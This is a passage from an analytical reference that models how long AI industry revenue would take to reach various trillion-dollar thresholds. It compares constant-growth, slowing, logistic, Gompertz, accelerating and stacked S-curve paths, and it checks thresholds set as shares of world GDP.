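How much the objection matters also depends on the threshold. You and Bye think that if benchmark scores keep rising and combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving in August 2027. In the base case, revenue passes $300 billion that month. A forecaster can therefore expect $1 trillion at some point without assuming AGI, although the date would slip if the models stalled. It is much harder to see how revenue could reach $10 trillion by October 2030 without far more capable AI, so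 a forecaster who gives that date needs separate grounds for expecting such progress.

Greenblatt mostly avoids circular reasoning because he gives the trend itself a probability. In 2025 he thought there was about a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially until it reached his threshold before 2030. (The match with the toy example is a coincidence.) From this he concluded only that enormous economic effects within four years were plausible. He also thought the extrapolation could not rule out much later dates, since progress might slow.

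## How far apart are the dates if growth slows as revenue rises?

The wait between two thresholds depends only on how fast revenue grows on its way from the lower one to the higher one. If g(R) is the growth rate when annual revenue is R, the wait between thresholds T1 and T2 is:

wait = ∫ dR ÷ (R × g(R)), from R = T1 to R = T2

The integral divides the climb into tiny percentage increases. Each increase has size dR ÷ R, dividing it by the growth rate gives the time it takes, and the sum of those times is the wait. When g is constant, the result is ln(T2 ÷ T1) ÷ g, which is the constant-growth formula again. (The rule also works if growth fades with the calendar and not with size, as long as g is the growth rate at the moment revenue passes R.)

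Doublings make this easier to picture. Revenue has to double about 3.3 times to get from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, whatever the growth path. If it triples every year, each doubling takes 7.6 months and the whole step takes 2.1 years. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the step takes much longer, because it consists of late doublings. The table follows the base case through nine doublings. (The waits and dates here and below are this reference's own calculations.)

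| Doubling | Constant growth | Growth rate falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion to $260 billion | 7.6 months | 9.1 months |
| $260 billion to $520 billion | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| $520 billion to $1.04 trillion | 7.6 months | 19 months |
| $1.04 trillion to $2.08 trillion | 7.6 months | 2.2 years |
| $2.08 trillion to $4.16 trillion | 7.6 months | 3.2 years |
| $4.16 trillion to $8.32 trillion | 7.6 months | 4.5 years |
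| $8.32 trillion to $16.6 trillion | 7.6 months | 6.4 years |
| $16.6 trillion to $33.3 trillion | 7.6 months | 9.2 years |
| $33.3 trillion to $66.6 trillion | 7.6 months | 13.2 years |

In the right-hand column, the ninth doubling takes about as long as the first six combined. Even the first doubling takes longer than it would under constant growth, because the growth rate is already falling as revenue rises from $130 billion to $260 billion.

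### Erdil's model

The 30% figure comes from the essay in which Erdil set the $20 trillion threshold. He compared three paths for revenue. On the first, the growth rate stays constant, so the slowdown per doubling is 0%. On the second, growth is linear, so revenue rises by the same number of dollars every year. An extra $100 billion is a 50% rise when the industry takes in $200 billion and a 25% rise when it takes in $400 billion, so the slowdown is 50% per doubling. Erdil found a third path, between these two, the most plausible for the AI industry. Its growth rate falls by around 30% per doubling, so the yearly gain in dollars still rises, but only by about 40% each time revenue doubles.

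He expected a slowdown mainly because Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising in a straight line since early 2023, by roughly $20 billion a quarter, and because very fast revenue growth usually slows as revenue gets larger, as it did for internet companies after the dotcom boom.

You and Bye describe why AI companies in particular might grow more slowly as they get larger. As the easy technical improvements run out, products mature and fewer potential customers remain, the growth multiple might fall from 3× to 2×, then to 1.5×, and eventually to the 1.2× or 1.3× of today's large technology companies. But they leave the question open, because each new level of ability could bring its own wave of adoption. Greenblatt is more doubtful that AI will follow the usual pattern. He thinks AI revenue has grown mostly because the technology improved, and sees no particular reason for that to slow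 unless investment or computing power runs out.

The 30% slowdown per doubling in Erdil's model is not unusual for a company that is still growing fast. Growth rates at fast-growing software companies fall by a third to a half per doubling once revenue exceeds $50 million, according to data from the investor ICONIQ. OpenAI's plans from 2025 were a little more optimistic than Erdil's model. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, the company expected its revenue to grow 2.3× in 2026, 2× in 2027 and 1.6× in 2028, a slowdown of about 25% per doubling. But those plans end at $100 billion. Nobody has data on how growth slows between $1 trillion and $100 trillion, because no company has ever had that much revenue.

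### The formula

Let d be the slowdown per doubling, R0 the starting revenue and g0 the starting growth rate. After n doublings the growth rate is g0 × (1 − d)^n, and the number of doublings between R0 and R is log2(R ÷ R0). Putting the two together gives the growth rate at any level of revenue:

g(R) = g0 × (R ÷ R0)^(−k), where k = −log2(1 − d)

The exponent k measures how strongly size slows growth. It is 0 for constant growth, 0.51 for a 30% slowdown and 1 for linear growth. Substituting this growth rate into the integral gives the wait until revenue reaches a threshold T:

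t = ((T ÷ R0)^k − 1) ÷ (k × g0)

For $10 trillion in the base case, T ÷ R0 is 76.9. Raising that to the power 0.515 gives 9.34, and subtracting 1 leaves 8.34. The divisor is 0.515 × 1.10, or 0.565, so the wait is 14.8 years. (The formula breaks down at k = 0, where it divides zero by zero, but as k shrinks it approaches the constant-growth formula.)

Multiplying a threshold by ten multiplies the term (T ÷ R0)^k by 10^k, so each tenfold rise in revenue takes 10^k times as long as the one before it. At a 30% slowdown, that is 3.3 times as long. Under constant growth, 10^k is 1 and every tenfold rise takes the same time.

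Solving the formula for revenue instead of time shows that revenue rises with time raised to the power 1 ÷ k. At 30% that power is 1.94, so Erdil's path is very nearly quadratic. Revenue grows roughly like the distance covered by a car accelerating steadily from rest, which takes a little over three times as long to go ten times as far.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for outbreaks that spread more slowly than exponentially. *GrowthPredict*, a toolbox for epidemic forecasting, gives the example of Ebola, which spreads through close contact, so each infected person can reach only a limited circle. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated outbreaks with growth just short of exponential, slowing by the equivalent of 2.7% per doubling. They fitted an exponential curve to the first three generations of infections and used it to forecast the next three,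 but the forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks.

That warning is about forecasting how large something will be by a given day, and it applies less strongly to forecasting dates. In the base case, a slowdown of 2.7% per doubling delays reaching $20 trillion by only six months. Chowell and Viboud observe that early data may be too limited to show which kind of growth is under way, which is more worrying for revenue forecasters.

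### Dates from the base case

If growth slows as revenue rises, the base case's 3× a year is only the pace at the end of October 2026, so revenue less than triples over the following year. With a 30% slowdown, revenue grows 2.4× in the first year, to about $310 billion, then 1.8× in the second and 1.6× in the third.

| Threshold | Constant growth | 30% slowdown per doubling | Yearly growth on arrival, 30% slowdown |
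|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.9 years (2028) | 3.3 years (2030) | 47% |
| $3.6 trillion | 3.0 years (2029) | 8.0 years (2034) | 22% |
| $6 trillion | 3.5 years (2030) | 10.9 years (2037) | 17% |
| $10 trillion | 4.0 years (2030) | 14.8 years (2041) | 12% |
| $20 trillion | 4.6 years (2031) | 21.8 years (2048) | 9% |
| $100 trillion | 6.0 years (2032) | 52.3 years (2079) | 4% |

The slowdown hardly matters if the threshold is low. It delays reaching $1 trillion by 17 months, four months more than the delay from assuming that revenue doubles each year instead of tripling, but it delays reaching $100 trillion by 46 years. Going from $1 trillion to $10 trillion takes 11.5 years and going from $10 trillion to $100 trillion takes 37.5, compared with 2.1 years each under constant growth. Even in the middle of the range, choosing a threshold of 5% of today's world GDP over 3% makes the date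 2.9 years later, compared with less than six months under constant growth.

The choice of threshold shifts the date much more if growth slows as revenue rises. Greenblatt's threshold for remote work is $2 trillion and Erdil's is $20 trillion. Revenue reaches them 2.1 years apart with constant growth, but 16 years apart with a 30% slowdown, in 2032 and 2048.

Larsen's range for AGI widens in the same way. If Anthropic's growth starts at 3× a year and slows by 30% per doubling, its revenue still passes $100 billion in January 2027 but doesn't reach $10 trillion until February 2046, almost 15 years later than under constant growth.

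If the growth rate stays constant, as in the AI Futures Project's extrapolation, revenue reaches $100 trillion about three years after it reaches $1 trillion. With the same starting revenue and initial growth multiple, a 30% slowdown would put $1 trillion about 9 years away and $100 trillion about 109 years away. A forecaster who expects that kind of slowdown needs to justify the choice of threshold before giving a date.

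The starting revenue also matters more when growth slows. Under constant growth, starting the two companies at $150 billion, which counts cloud sales Anthropic's way, instead of $130 billion changes the dates by less than two months. With a 30% slowdown and the same initial growth rate, the higher figure brings the $20 trillion date forward by 1.7 years and the $100 trillion date by almost 4, because the model ties the growth rate to the starting revenue. In the model, an industry still tripling at $150 billion grows faster at every later revenue level than one that was tripling at $130 billion.

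Starting the model a year earlier gives a more extreme example. By Greenblatt's estimate, AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, and it was tripling every year. With a 30% slowdown, the model reaches $20 trillion 60 years later, in about 2085. With the same slowdown, it gives 2048 when started from the base case. Revenue rose more than sixfold between the two starting points. A forecaster using the model in 2025 would have expected the growth rate to fall by more than half over that period, but the base case has the same growth rate as 2025. If growth holds up for another year or two, the model's date will probably move by decades again.

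Every wait is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate, so replacing 3× with 7.5×, the annual pace that You and Bye estimate for the first months of 2026, cuts all the waits by 45%. The step from $10 trillion to $100 trillion still takes 20 years, and each step remains 3.3 times as long as the one before.

### Milder and steeper slowdowns

Erdil's "around 30%" is a judgment, and small changes to it have large effects.

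| Slowdown per doubling | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $10 trillion to $100 trillion | Second step relative to first | Base case to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (constant growth) | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 1× | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 1.4× | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 6.0 years | 12.6 years | 2.1× | 11.5 years |
| 30% | 11.5 years | 37.5 years | 3.3× | 21.8 years |
| 40% | 25 years | 135 years | 5.5× | 49 years |
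| 50% (linear growth) | 63 years | 630 years | 10× | 139 years |

The last row is easy to check by hand. A growth rate of 1.10 on $130 billion means that revenue is rising by $143 billion a year, and under linear growth that amount stays constant. The first step requires another $9 trillion of annual revenue, which takes 63 years at that pace. The second requires another $90 trillion and takes ten times as long.

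With a slowdown of 10%, the threshold matters only moderately. Revenue takes a little over eight years to grow from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, about twice as long as with constant growth. With a slowdown of 40%, the same increase takes 160 years. How much the threshold matters therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody knows to within ten percentage points.

A single percentage also probably could not hold over the whole range. In the formula, growth slows by the same percentage with each doubling from $130 billion to $100 trillion, nearly ten doublings, although the obstacles at the two ends would presumably be different. A shortage of chips might slow growth at $500 billion and then ease. At $20 trillion, AI companies would already be doing much of the world's office work and would have to look for customers elsewhere. In a discussion of revenue forecasts, one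 participant argued that forecasts should assume a slowdown by default because startups nearly always slow down, but added that relying strictly on that record would imply that AGI never arrives, since no startup has ever grown to the size of the world economy. Any percentage taken from ordinary companies has the same problem.

Erdil expects growth to accelerate once AI has automated much of the economy, because companies will reinvest the extra output in chips, factories and research. A path on which the growth rate only falls leaves out this acceleration. The dates for $100 trillion are therefore harder to believe than those for $1 trillion, since Erdil thinks the acceleration would begin in the sort of economy where AI revenue is tens of trillions of dollars.

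### Erdil's own forecast

Erdil's dates start from Nvidia's revenue. He writes that growth at a constant rate would take it to $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years, while the linear trend would take centuries. The essay doesn't state his starting figure, but a run rate of about $150 billion at the start of 2025 fits the linear trend he describes. It also roughly fits Epoch AI's account, in which Nvidia's revenue slightly more than doubled each year for two years from about $28 billion.

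From $150 billion, reaching $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years requires a growth multiple of 1.8× to 2.0×. On the linear trend, revenue rises by $80 billion a year and takes about 250 years to get there. Both results match what Erdil wrote. (Nvidia has since left the linear trend well behind, with Nvidia reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter alone.)

His preferred path is harder to reproduce. With the same starting revenue and growth rate, a 30% slowdown gives 32 to 36 years, but his stated median for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, which would require a 22% slowdown.

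One possible explanation is that the median doesn't come from revenue alone. He uses a separate argument about computing power to estimate when AI work will overtake human work, with $10 trillion a year going to data-center computing. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years that sum would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This estimate of 20 years doesn't use a revenue curve. If Nvidia's revenue had to reach only $10 trillion, the reconstruction would give 21 to 24 years, close to his median.

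Erdil also allows for faster progress. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power, and about a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years. A forecaster who combines possibilities like these with a slow central path will get an earlier median date than the path alone implies.

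Or Erdil may have been changing his mind. In an Epoch AI podcast from around the same time, he compared expectations with Matthew Barnett, then also a researcher there, who was more optimistic. Erdil gave a median of perhaps 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, down from 40 in November 2023. The 30-year figure is close to what the reconstruction gives.

Erdil said he changed his mind because revenue growth had slowed only a little, and less than he had expected. In 2023 he had expected growth to slow as the leading AI developers got bigger, and thought they might be taking in $30 billion to $100 billion a year after ten years. By the time of the podcast he expected them to get there by 2028 or 2029. Even the revised guess was too cautious, as Anthropic alone reached a run rate of $81 billion in October 2026. Erdil deserves credit for naming revenue as the evidence that would change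 his mind, but his record on this question is a reason to put some weight on slowdowns milder than 30%.

### Does any slowdown mean decades?

Erdil anticipated doubts about the 30% figure. He wrote that it affects the exact date but not the broader conclusion, since "anything pricing in some slowdown" on top of the exponential trend would still put automation decades away. If that were right, the choice between 10%, 20% and 30% would matter much less to his argument than the table suggests.

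Erdil's conclusion that $20 trillion is at least 20 years away doesn't hold for mild slowdowns. With a slowdown of 10% per doubling, the base case reaches $20 trillion in about 7 years. That could reflect how much revenue has grown since Erdil wrote, but the reconstruction from Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 gives only about 11 years at 10%, and about 18 at 20%. For $20 trillion to be at least 20 years away, the slowdown must be at least about 22% from his starting point, or about 29% from the base case. Erdil's preferred figure is above both, so his conclusion follows from the slowdown he expects.

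His probabilities fit this reading better than the sentence does. In the reconstruction, revenue reaches $20 trillion within ten years only if the slowdown is about 7% or less. Someone who gives automation a 30% chance within ten years must either think such a mild slowdown is plausible or expect automation to come in some way that the revenue trend doesn't capture.

Two forecasters could agree about how AI revenue will grow and still disagree about whether transformative AI is decades away, because they use different revenue thresholds. In the base case, revenue reaches Greenblatt's $2 trillion in 5.5 years with a 30% slowdown, and in 13 years even if growth is linear from now on. It would take two decades only if the yearly gain in dollars shrank. Reaching $100 trillion takes 21 years with a slowdown of just 20%.

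## What if growth fades with time or meets a ceiling?

Decaying growth can take several shapes, and the first few years do little to tell them apart. Suppose that the growth rate falls by 30% every year, instead of by 30% every time revenue doubles. Starting from the base case, revenue after three years is about $980 billion on the yearly path and $890 billion on the per-doubling path. The per-doubling path goes on to reach $10 trillion in 2041, but the yearly path never gets past $2.8 trillion. (These figures, like the other waits and dates below, are this reference's own calculations.)

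The yearly path has a ceiling, a revenue level it approaches but never passes. Biologists also sort growth curves by whether they have a ceiling. *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth through an integrated imaging and mathematical modeling* (Gunnarsson, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared several curves on tiny colon tumors grown in the laboratory. Exponential growth has no ceiling, and neither does power-law growth, the equation behind a fixed slowdown per doubling. The Gompertz and logistic curves both level off, and the Gompertz curve described the tumors well.

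Every path worked out below reaches $1 trillion in 2028 or 2029. For $100 trillion, the dates run from 2030 to never.

### Growth that fades with time

On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls by the same share every year, however large or small revenue has become. The curve suits a forecaster who thinks that AI is growing fast mainly because it is new. The growth rate after t years is:

g(t) = g0 × e^(−λt)

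Here λ sets the speed of the fading. It is 0.105 if the growth rate falls by 10% a year and 0.223 if it falls by 20%. Adding up the growth over time gives revenue:

R(t) = R0 × e^((g0 ÷ λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)))

As the years pass, e^(−λt) shrinks toward zero, so revenue approaches R0 × e^(g0 ÷ λ), which is the ceiling. At 20% a year, g0 ÷ λ is 1.10 ÷ 0.223, or 4.92. Raising e to that power gives 137, and 137 times $130 billion is about $18 trillion. For any threshold T below the ceiling, the wait is:

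t = −ln(1 − λ × ln(T ÷ R0) ÷ g0) ÷ λ

| Yearly fall in growth rate | Ceiling | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $20 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (constant growth) | none | 1.9 years (2028) | 4.0 years (2030) | 4.6 years (2031) | 6.0 years (2032) |
| 10% | $4,400 trillion | 2.1 years (2028) | 5.1 years (2031) | 6.3 years (2033) | 9.6 years (2036) |
| 15% | $112 trillion | 2.2 years (2029) | 6.3 years (2033) | 8.4 years (2035) | 25 years (2051) |
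| 20% | $18 trillion | 2.4 years (2029) | 9.6 years (2036) | never | never |
| 30% | $2.8 trillion | 3.0 years (2029) | never | never | never |

If growth falls by 20% a year instead of 10%, revenue reaches $1 trillion four months later and $10 trillion four and a half years later, and it never reaches $100 trillion. With the 20% fall, Larsen's upper threshold of $10 trillion gives a date of 2036, but revenue never reaches Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion, which is only twice as high.

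The Gompertz curve has a ceiling because each doubling in size subtracts the same amount from the growth rate. This follows from an equivalent form of the curve given by Gunnarsson and colleagues, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the current size. With a 20% yearly fall, each doubling takes 0.155 off a growth rate that starts at 1.10, so the rate reaches zero at 7.1 doublings. In Erdil's path, each doubling instead cuts the growth rate by a fixed percentage, so the rate never reaches zero and the path keeps climbing, however slowly.

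A Gompertz ceiling is little evidence of how much the world could spend on AI. It is only a by-product of the starting growth rate and the speed of fading, and it is extremely sensitive to both because their ratio is in the exponent. If growth fades by 20% a year, starting at 2× instead of 3× lowers the ceiling from $18 trillion to $2.9 trillion. Starting at 7.5×, the annual pace of early 2026, raises it to about $1,100 trillion, nine times today's world GDP.

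### Growth toward a fixed ceiling

The logistic curve starts from the ceiling instead. Its growth rate depends on how much room is left:

g(R) = r × (1 − R ÷ K)

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate that revenue would have if the ceiling were infinitely far away. When revenue reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of r. The wait until revenue reaches a threshold T is:

t = ln((T ÷ (K − T)) × ((K − R0) ÷ R0)) ÷ r

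One possible ceiling is $12 trillion a year, the cost of all the world's present paid work at Amodei's price for AI labor. With that ceiling and the base case's current growth rate, revenue reaches $6 trillion after 4.1 years, $10 trillion after 5.5 and $11 trillion after 6.2. It reaches $11.9 trillion after 8.4 years and $11.99 trillion after 10.4, but never reaches $12 trillion. Close to the ceiling, raising the threshold by less than 1% delays the date by about two years, as much as a tenfold increase does under constant growth.

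Nobody knows where the ceiling is, though, and the next table shows that we would learn little about it from the coming two years of revenue. Every row starts at the end of October 2026, with revenue at $130 billion and growing at the same rate.

| Ceiling | Revenue, October 2027 | Revenue, October 2028 | Wait for $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $390 billion | $1.17 trillion | 4.0 years |
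| $100 trillion | $390 billion | $1.16 trillion | 4.0 years |
| $20 trillion | $388 billion | $1.13 trillion | 4.5 years |
| $12 trillion | $386 billion | $1.10 trillion | 5.5 years |
| $10.1 trillion | $385 billion | $1.09 trillion | 8.0 years |
| $10 trillion | $385 billion | $1.09 trillion | never |

A ceiling of $10 trillion lowers revenue after one year by only about $5 billion. The choice of accounting rule for OpenAI's cloud sales makes four times as much difference.

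*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) examines S-shaped curves fitted to data over time and finds that they often match the past well but tend to predict the future badly, unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. The inflection point is where yearly gains stop rising and start to shrink, which on a logistic curve happens at half the ceiling. Earlier data contain little information about what will eventually slow growth. Fits made too early also tend to place the inflection point near the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that would be $260 billion, below even the $1 trillion threshold.

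More frequent revenue reports would not help much in estimating the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve are good for estimating the growth rate and the starting size, but leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. A few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many points at one end, according to *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025). Modis (2007), who fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue, also points out that proper confidence levels require a known margin of error for each data point, which nobody can rigorously set for a company's revenue.

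Facebook is a good example of what can go wrong. Cauwels and Sornette (2011), in *Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, estimated the company's value before it went public by forecasting how many users it would have. Facebook had 750 million users in July 2011, and exponential curves fitted to its history passed the world's population before the end of 2012. So they plotted the growth rate against the number of users, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to where growth would be zero. Refining this estimate with a fit to the whole curve gave a ceiling of 840 million. Their "extreme growth" scenario, at the edge of a 95% confidence interval, stopped at 1.82 billion.

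Cauwels and Sornette were right that Facebook's exponential growth could not last, but it now has more than 3 billion users, over three and a half times their central estimate of the ceiling. Much of their evidence for a ceiling came from the last two user counts, since an exponential curve fitted the data well until February 2010. If a forecaster underestimated the ceiling on AI revenue by the same factor, they would put a true ceiling of $20 trillion below $6 trillion and conclude that revenue could never reach $10 trillion, when it was due to do so in 2031.

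A more recent case concerns AI itself. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of the error for METR's exponential curve, though they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released broke away from their S-curve.

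A forecaster who knew the ceiling would still have to choose a curve. The logistic and the Gompertz are the two S-curves that technology forecasters use most, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Given the same starting revenue, initial growth rate and ceiling of $18 trillion, revenue reaches $10 trillion in 4.7 years on the logistic curve and 9.6 years on the Gompertz. The Gompertz takes longer because its growth rate starts to fade immediately, while logistic growth stays close to exponential until revenue is a sizable fraction of the ceiling.

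Past data may not settle that choice either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted both curves to the best AI scores on several benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the logistic scored 16.7 and the Gompertz 16.8 on a standard measure of fit where lower is better. On the programming test HumanEval, the Gompertz fit slightly better, but its fitted ceiling was 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

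### Growth that settles at a mature rate

Growth can also slow without stopping. In the sequence You and Bye describe, growth falls from 3× a year to 2×, then 1.5×, then a mature rate of 20% to 30%, but they don't say how long each stage would last. If the first three stages last a year each, revenue rises ninefold to $1.17 trillion by the end of October 2029 and grows at the mature rate after that.

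With a mature rate of 25%, revenue reaches $1 trillion after 2.6 years, $10 trillion after 12.6 and $100 trillion after 22.9. The last tenfold step takes 10.3 years, and so would every later one, because growth is by then constant. The constant-growth formula then applies, with the natural logarithm of 1.25, or 0.22, as the growth rate. This path and Erdil's 30% slowdown per doubling both reach $3.6 trillion in about 8 years. Erdil's growth rate keeps falling after that, so his path takes 52 years to reach $100 trillion, more than twice as long.

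The extrapolated date depends heavily on the mature growth rate. Within You and Bye's range, the wait for $100 trillion is 20 years at 30% and 27 years at 20%. Investors valuing a company usually assume much slower long-run growth. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), which calculates how much revenue would justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, tests long-run rates of 2% and zero. At 2%, revenue takes 116 years to grow tenfold. At zero, revenue stops growing at $1.17 trillion.

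Annual growth of 25% is mature only by the standards of technology companies. At that rate, an industry with $100 trillion in annual revenue would add $25 trillion the next year, about a fifth of today's world GDP. A forecaster who uses this path for the highest thresholds therefore still assumes that AI will transform the economy, but over decades.

### Growth that speeds up

The growth rate could also rise, for instance if AI speeds up AI research or companies reinvest their revenue in more computing power. If it rises by 10% each time revenue doubles, revenue reaches $1 trillion after 1.6 years, $10 trillion after 3.0 and $100 trillion after 4.0. These figures come from the formula for a slowdown per doubling, with the slowdown set to −10%.

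These dates are close together because each tenfold increase in revenue takes 27% less time than the one before. Raising the threshold from $1 trillion to $100 trillion delays the date by only 2.3 years, compared with 4.2 under constant growth and 20 on the path where growth settles at 25%. The early difference would again be small, with revenue in October 2027 at about $428 billion, 10% more than under constant growth.

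Taken literally, revenue on this path becomes infinite in mid-2033, because the steps shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 6.6 years. Something would have to slow growth before then. At $100 trillion, revenue would be growing at a pace of about 15× a year, and it is hard to believe that anyone could build chip factories and power plants fast enough to support that. The bunching is more believable between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, where the pace rises from about 4× to 7× a year.

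### Stacked S-curves

Growth could also alternate between slowing and speeding up, unlike the paths considered so far, which each bend in only one direction. An industry often grows through a series of S-curves, each from a new product or technology that starts small, spreads quickly and then runs out of new customers. Total growth slows as one curve flattens and picks up again when the next becomes large enough to affect the total.

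You and Bye see something like this in AI's short history. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to 3× in 2024. They suggest the 2026 surge may have a similar cause, because AI coding agents became good enough in late 2025 for many more people to want them. If so, growth may soon slow again unless agents cross another threshold of ability, such as taking on large projects or automating office work outside programming.

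The dates for the higher thresholds could move by more than a decade depending on whether each advance in ability starts its own wave of adoption. All three paths in the table below grow by 3×, 2× and 1.5× over the first three years, so they are identical until the end of October 2029. After that, revenue either settles at 25% growth or repeats the three-year sequence.

| After October 2029 | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
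|---|---|---|---|
| No new wave, 25% growth | 2.6 years (2029) | 12.6 years (2039) | 22.9 years (2049) |
| One more wave, then 25% growth | 2.6 years (2029) | 5.9 years (2032) | 16.1 years (2042) |
| A new wave every three years | 2.6 years (2029) | 5.9 years (2032) | 9.0 years (2035) |

If a new wave arrives every three years, growth slows twice in each cycle, but it still averages 2.1× a year over the long run, and revenue takes a little over three years to grow tenfold. A forecaster who saw growth fall to 1.5× in 2029 and concluded that the industry had matured would misdate the $10 trillion threshold by almost seven years. OpenAI's flat revenue since September raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Landymore reports that insiders blame a disappointing new model. A better model might restart growth, or OpenAI might have reached the top of its current growth curve.

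Stacking S-curves does not guarantee sustained growth. Ge and colleagues analyze a model in which overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, with inflection points spaced evenly in time. Each technology adds about the same amount to the growth rate until its inflection point and almost nothing afterward. With four technologies, growth therefore loses about a quarter of its original rate as each one levels off. Progress can look roughly exponential for a long time, but it stops after the last technology matures unless someone invents another.

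According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record followed this pattern. Three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, each improved until it reached its limits and a better kind replaced it. The record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. New solar installations, by contrast, kept growing even though forecasters predicted year after year that they would level off.

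Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that a poorly understood trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, the rule gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. If the revenue trend began at the start of 2023, the rule gives it roughly even odds of lasting the four years it needs to reach $10 trillion. But the rule depends only on a trend's age. For a trend of a given age, it gives revenue the same odds of tripling from $30 trillion as from $1 billion, although tripling from $30 trillion would require revenue close to three quarters of today's world GDP.

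## Does a share of world GDP give different dates from a fixed sum?

Five percent of world GDP is $6 trillion today. If the world economy grows 5% a year, the same share will be worth $7.7 trillion in five years and almost $16 trillion in twenty. A threshold of $6 trillion and a threshold of 5% of world GDP therefore start out equal and drift apart. If AI revenue keeps tripling, it reaches the 5% share only two months after it reaches $6 trillion. If its growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, the delay is about seven and a half years, and revenue never reaches a 10% share at all. (These waits and the other results worked out below are this reference's own calculations.)

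### World GDP in current dollars

AI companies report revenue in current dollars, which include inflation, so their revenue should be compared with GDP in current dollars. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projects that world output will grow by an average of 5.0% a year from 2025, to $158.4 trillion in 2031. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025), published the previous October, projects the same average rate, with output rising from $117.2 trillion in 2025 to $149.6 trillion in 2030.

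Headline growth figures, such as the 3.1% for 2026 in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), are lower than the 5% because they exclude inflation. When the IMF weights countries at market exchange rates, as the base case does, inflation-adjusted growth is 2.6% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2031, so about half of the 5% comes from rising prices.

World GDP in dollars fell by 2.6% in 2020 and rose by 14% in 2021, and it grew by an average of 4.4% a year from 2018 to 2025. Exchange rates cause some of this variation, since a stronger dollar makes other countries' output worth less in dollars. In its October 2026 projections, the IMF assumes that most inflation-adjusted exchange rates will stay at their August level. So 5% is a reasonable growth rate for the next few years, but some of the calculations below use it for decades, which is only an assumption.

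### If revenue keeps tripling

Let γ be the growth rate of world GDP. For growth of 5% a year it is the natural logarithm of 1.05, or 0.049. If a share is worth T today, it will be worth T × e^(γt) after t years. Revenue reaches it when R0 × e^(gt) = T × e^(γt), which gives:

t = ln(T ÷ R0) ÷ (g − γ)

This formula differs from the fixed-sum formula only in subtracting γ from the growth rate. Subtracting 0.049 from 1.10 makes every wait about 5% longer. The table compares the two kinds of threshold, first with constant growth and then with a slowdown.

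| Share of world GDP | Worth today | Constant growth, fixed sum | Constant growth, share | 30% slowdown, fixed sum | 30% slowdown, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 3% | $3.6 trillion | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 8.0 years | 11.2 years |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 10.9 years | 18.4 years |
| 7% | $8.4 trillion | 3.8 years | 4.0 years | 13.3 years | 32 years |
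| 10% | $12 trillion | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 16.4 years | never |
| 83% | $100 trillion | 6.0 years | 6.3 years | 52 years | never |

The correction for GDP growth is small only because revenue is growing so much faster than GDP. On the path where AI revenue growth settles at 25% a year, the correction is six years, since revenue takes 23 years to reach $100 trillion and 29 years to reach 83% of world GDP.

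### Why a slowdown puts a limit on AI's share

With a 30% slowdown per doubling, revenue itself has no ceiling, but its share of the economy does. The peak takes five steps to work out:

1. AI's share is revenue divided by GDP, so the share grows at the rate g(R) − γ. It rises as long as revenue is growing faster than GDP, and it peaks when the two growth rates are equal.
2. Revenue's growth rate starts at 1.10 and has to fall to 0.049, which means dividing it by 22.5. Each doubling of revenue multiplies the rate by 0.7. The number of doublings is ln(22.5) ÷ −ln(0.7), or 8.7.
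3. Doubling 8.7 times multiplies revenue by 425, which takes it from $130 billion to $55 trillion.
4. In the formula for the wait, (T ÷ R0)^k is the factor by which the growth rate has fallen, again 22.5. The wait is therefore (22.5 − 1) ÷ 0.565, or 38 years.
5. In 38 years GDP growing at 5% rises 6.4-fold, from $120 trillion to about $770 trillion. Revenue of $55 trillion is 7.2% of that.

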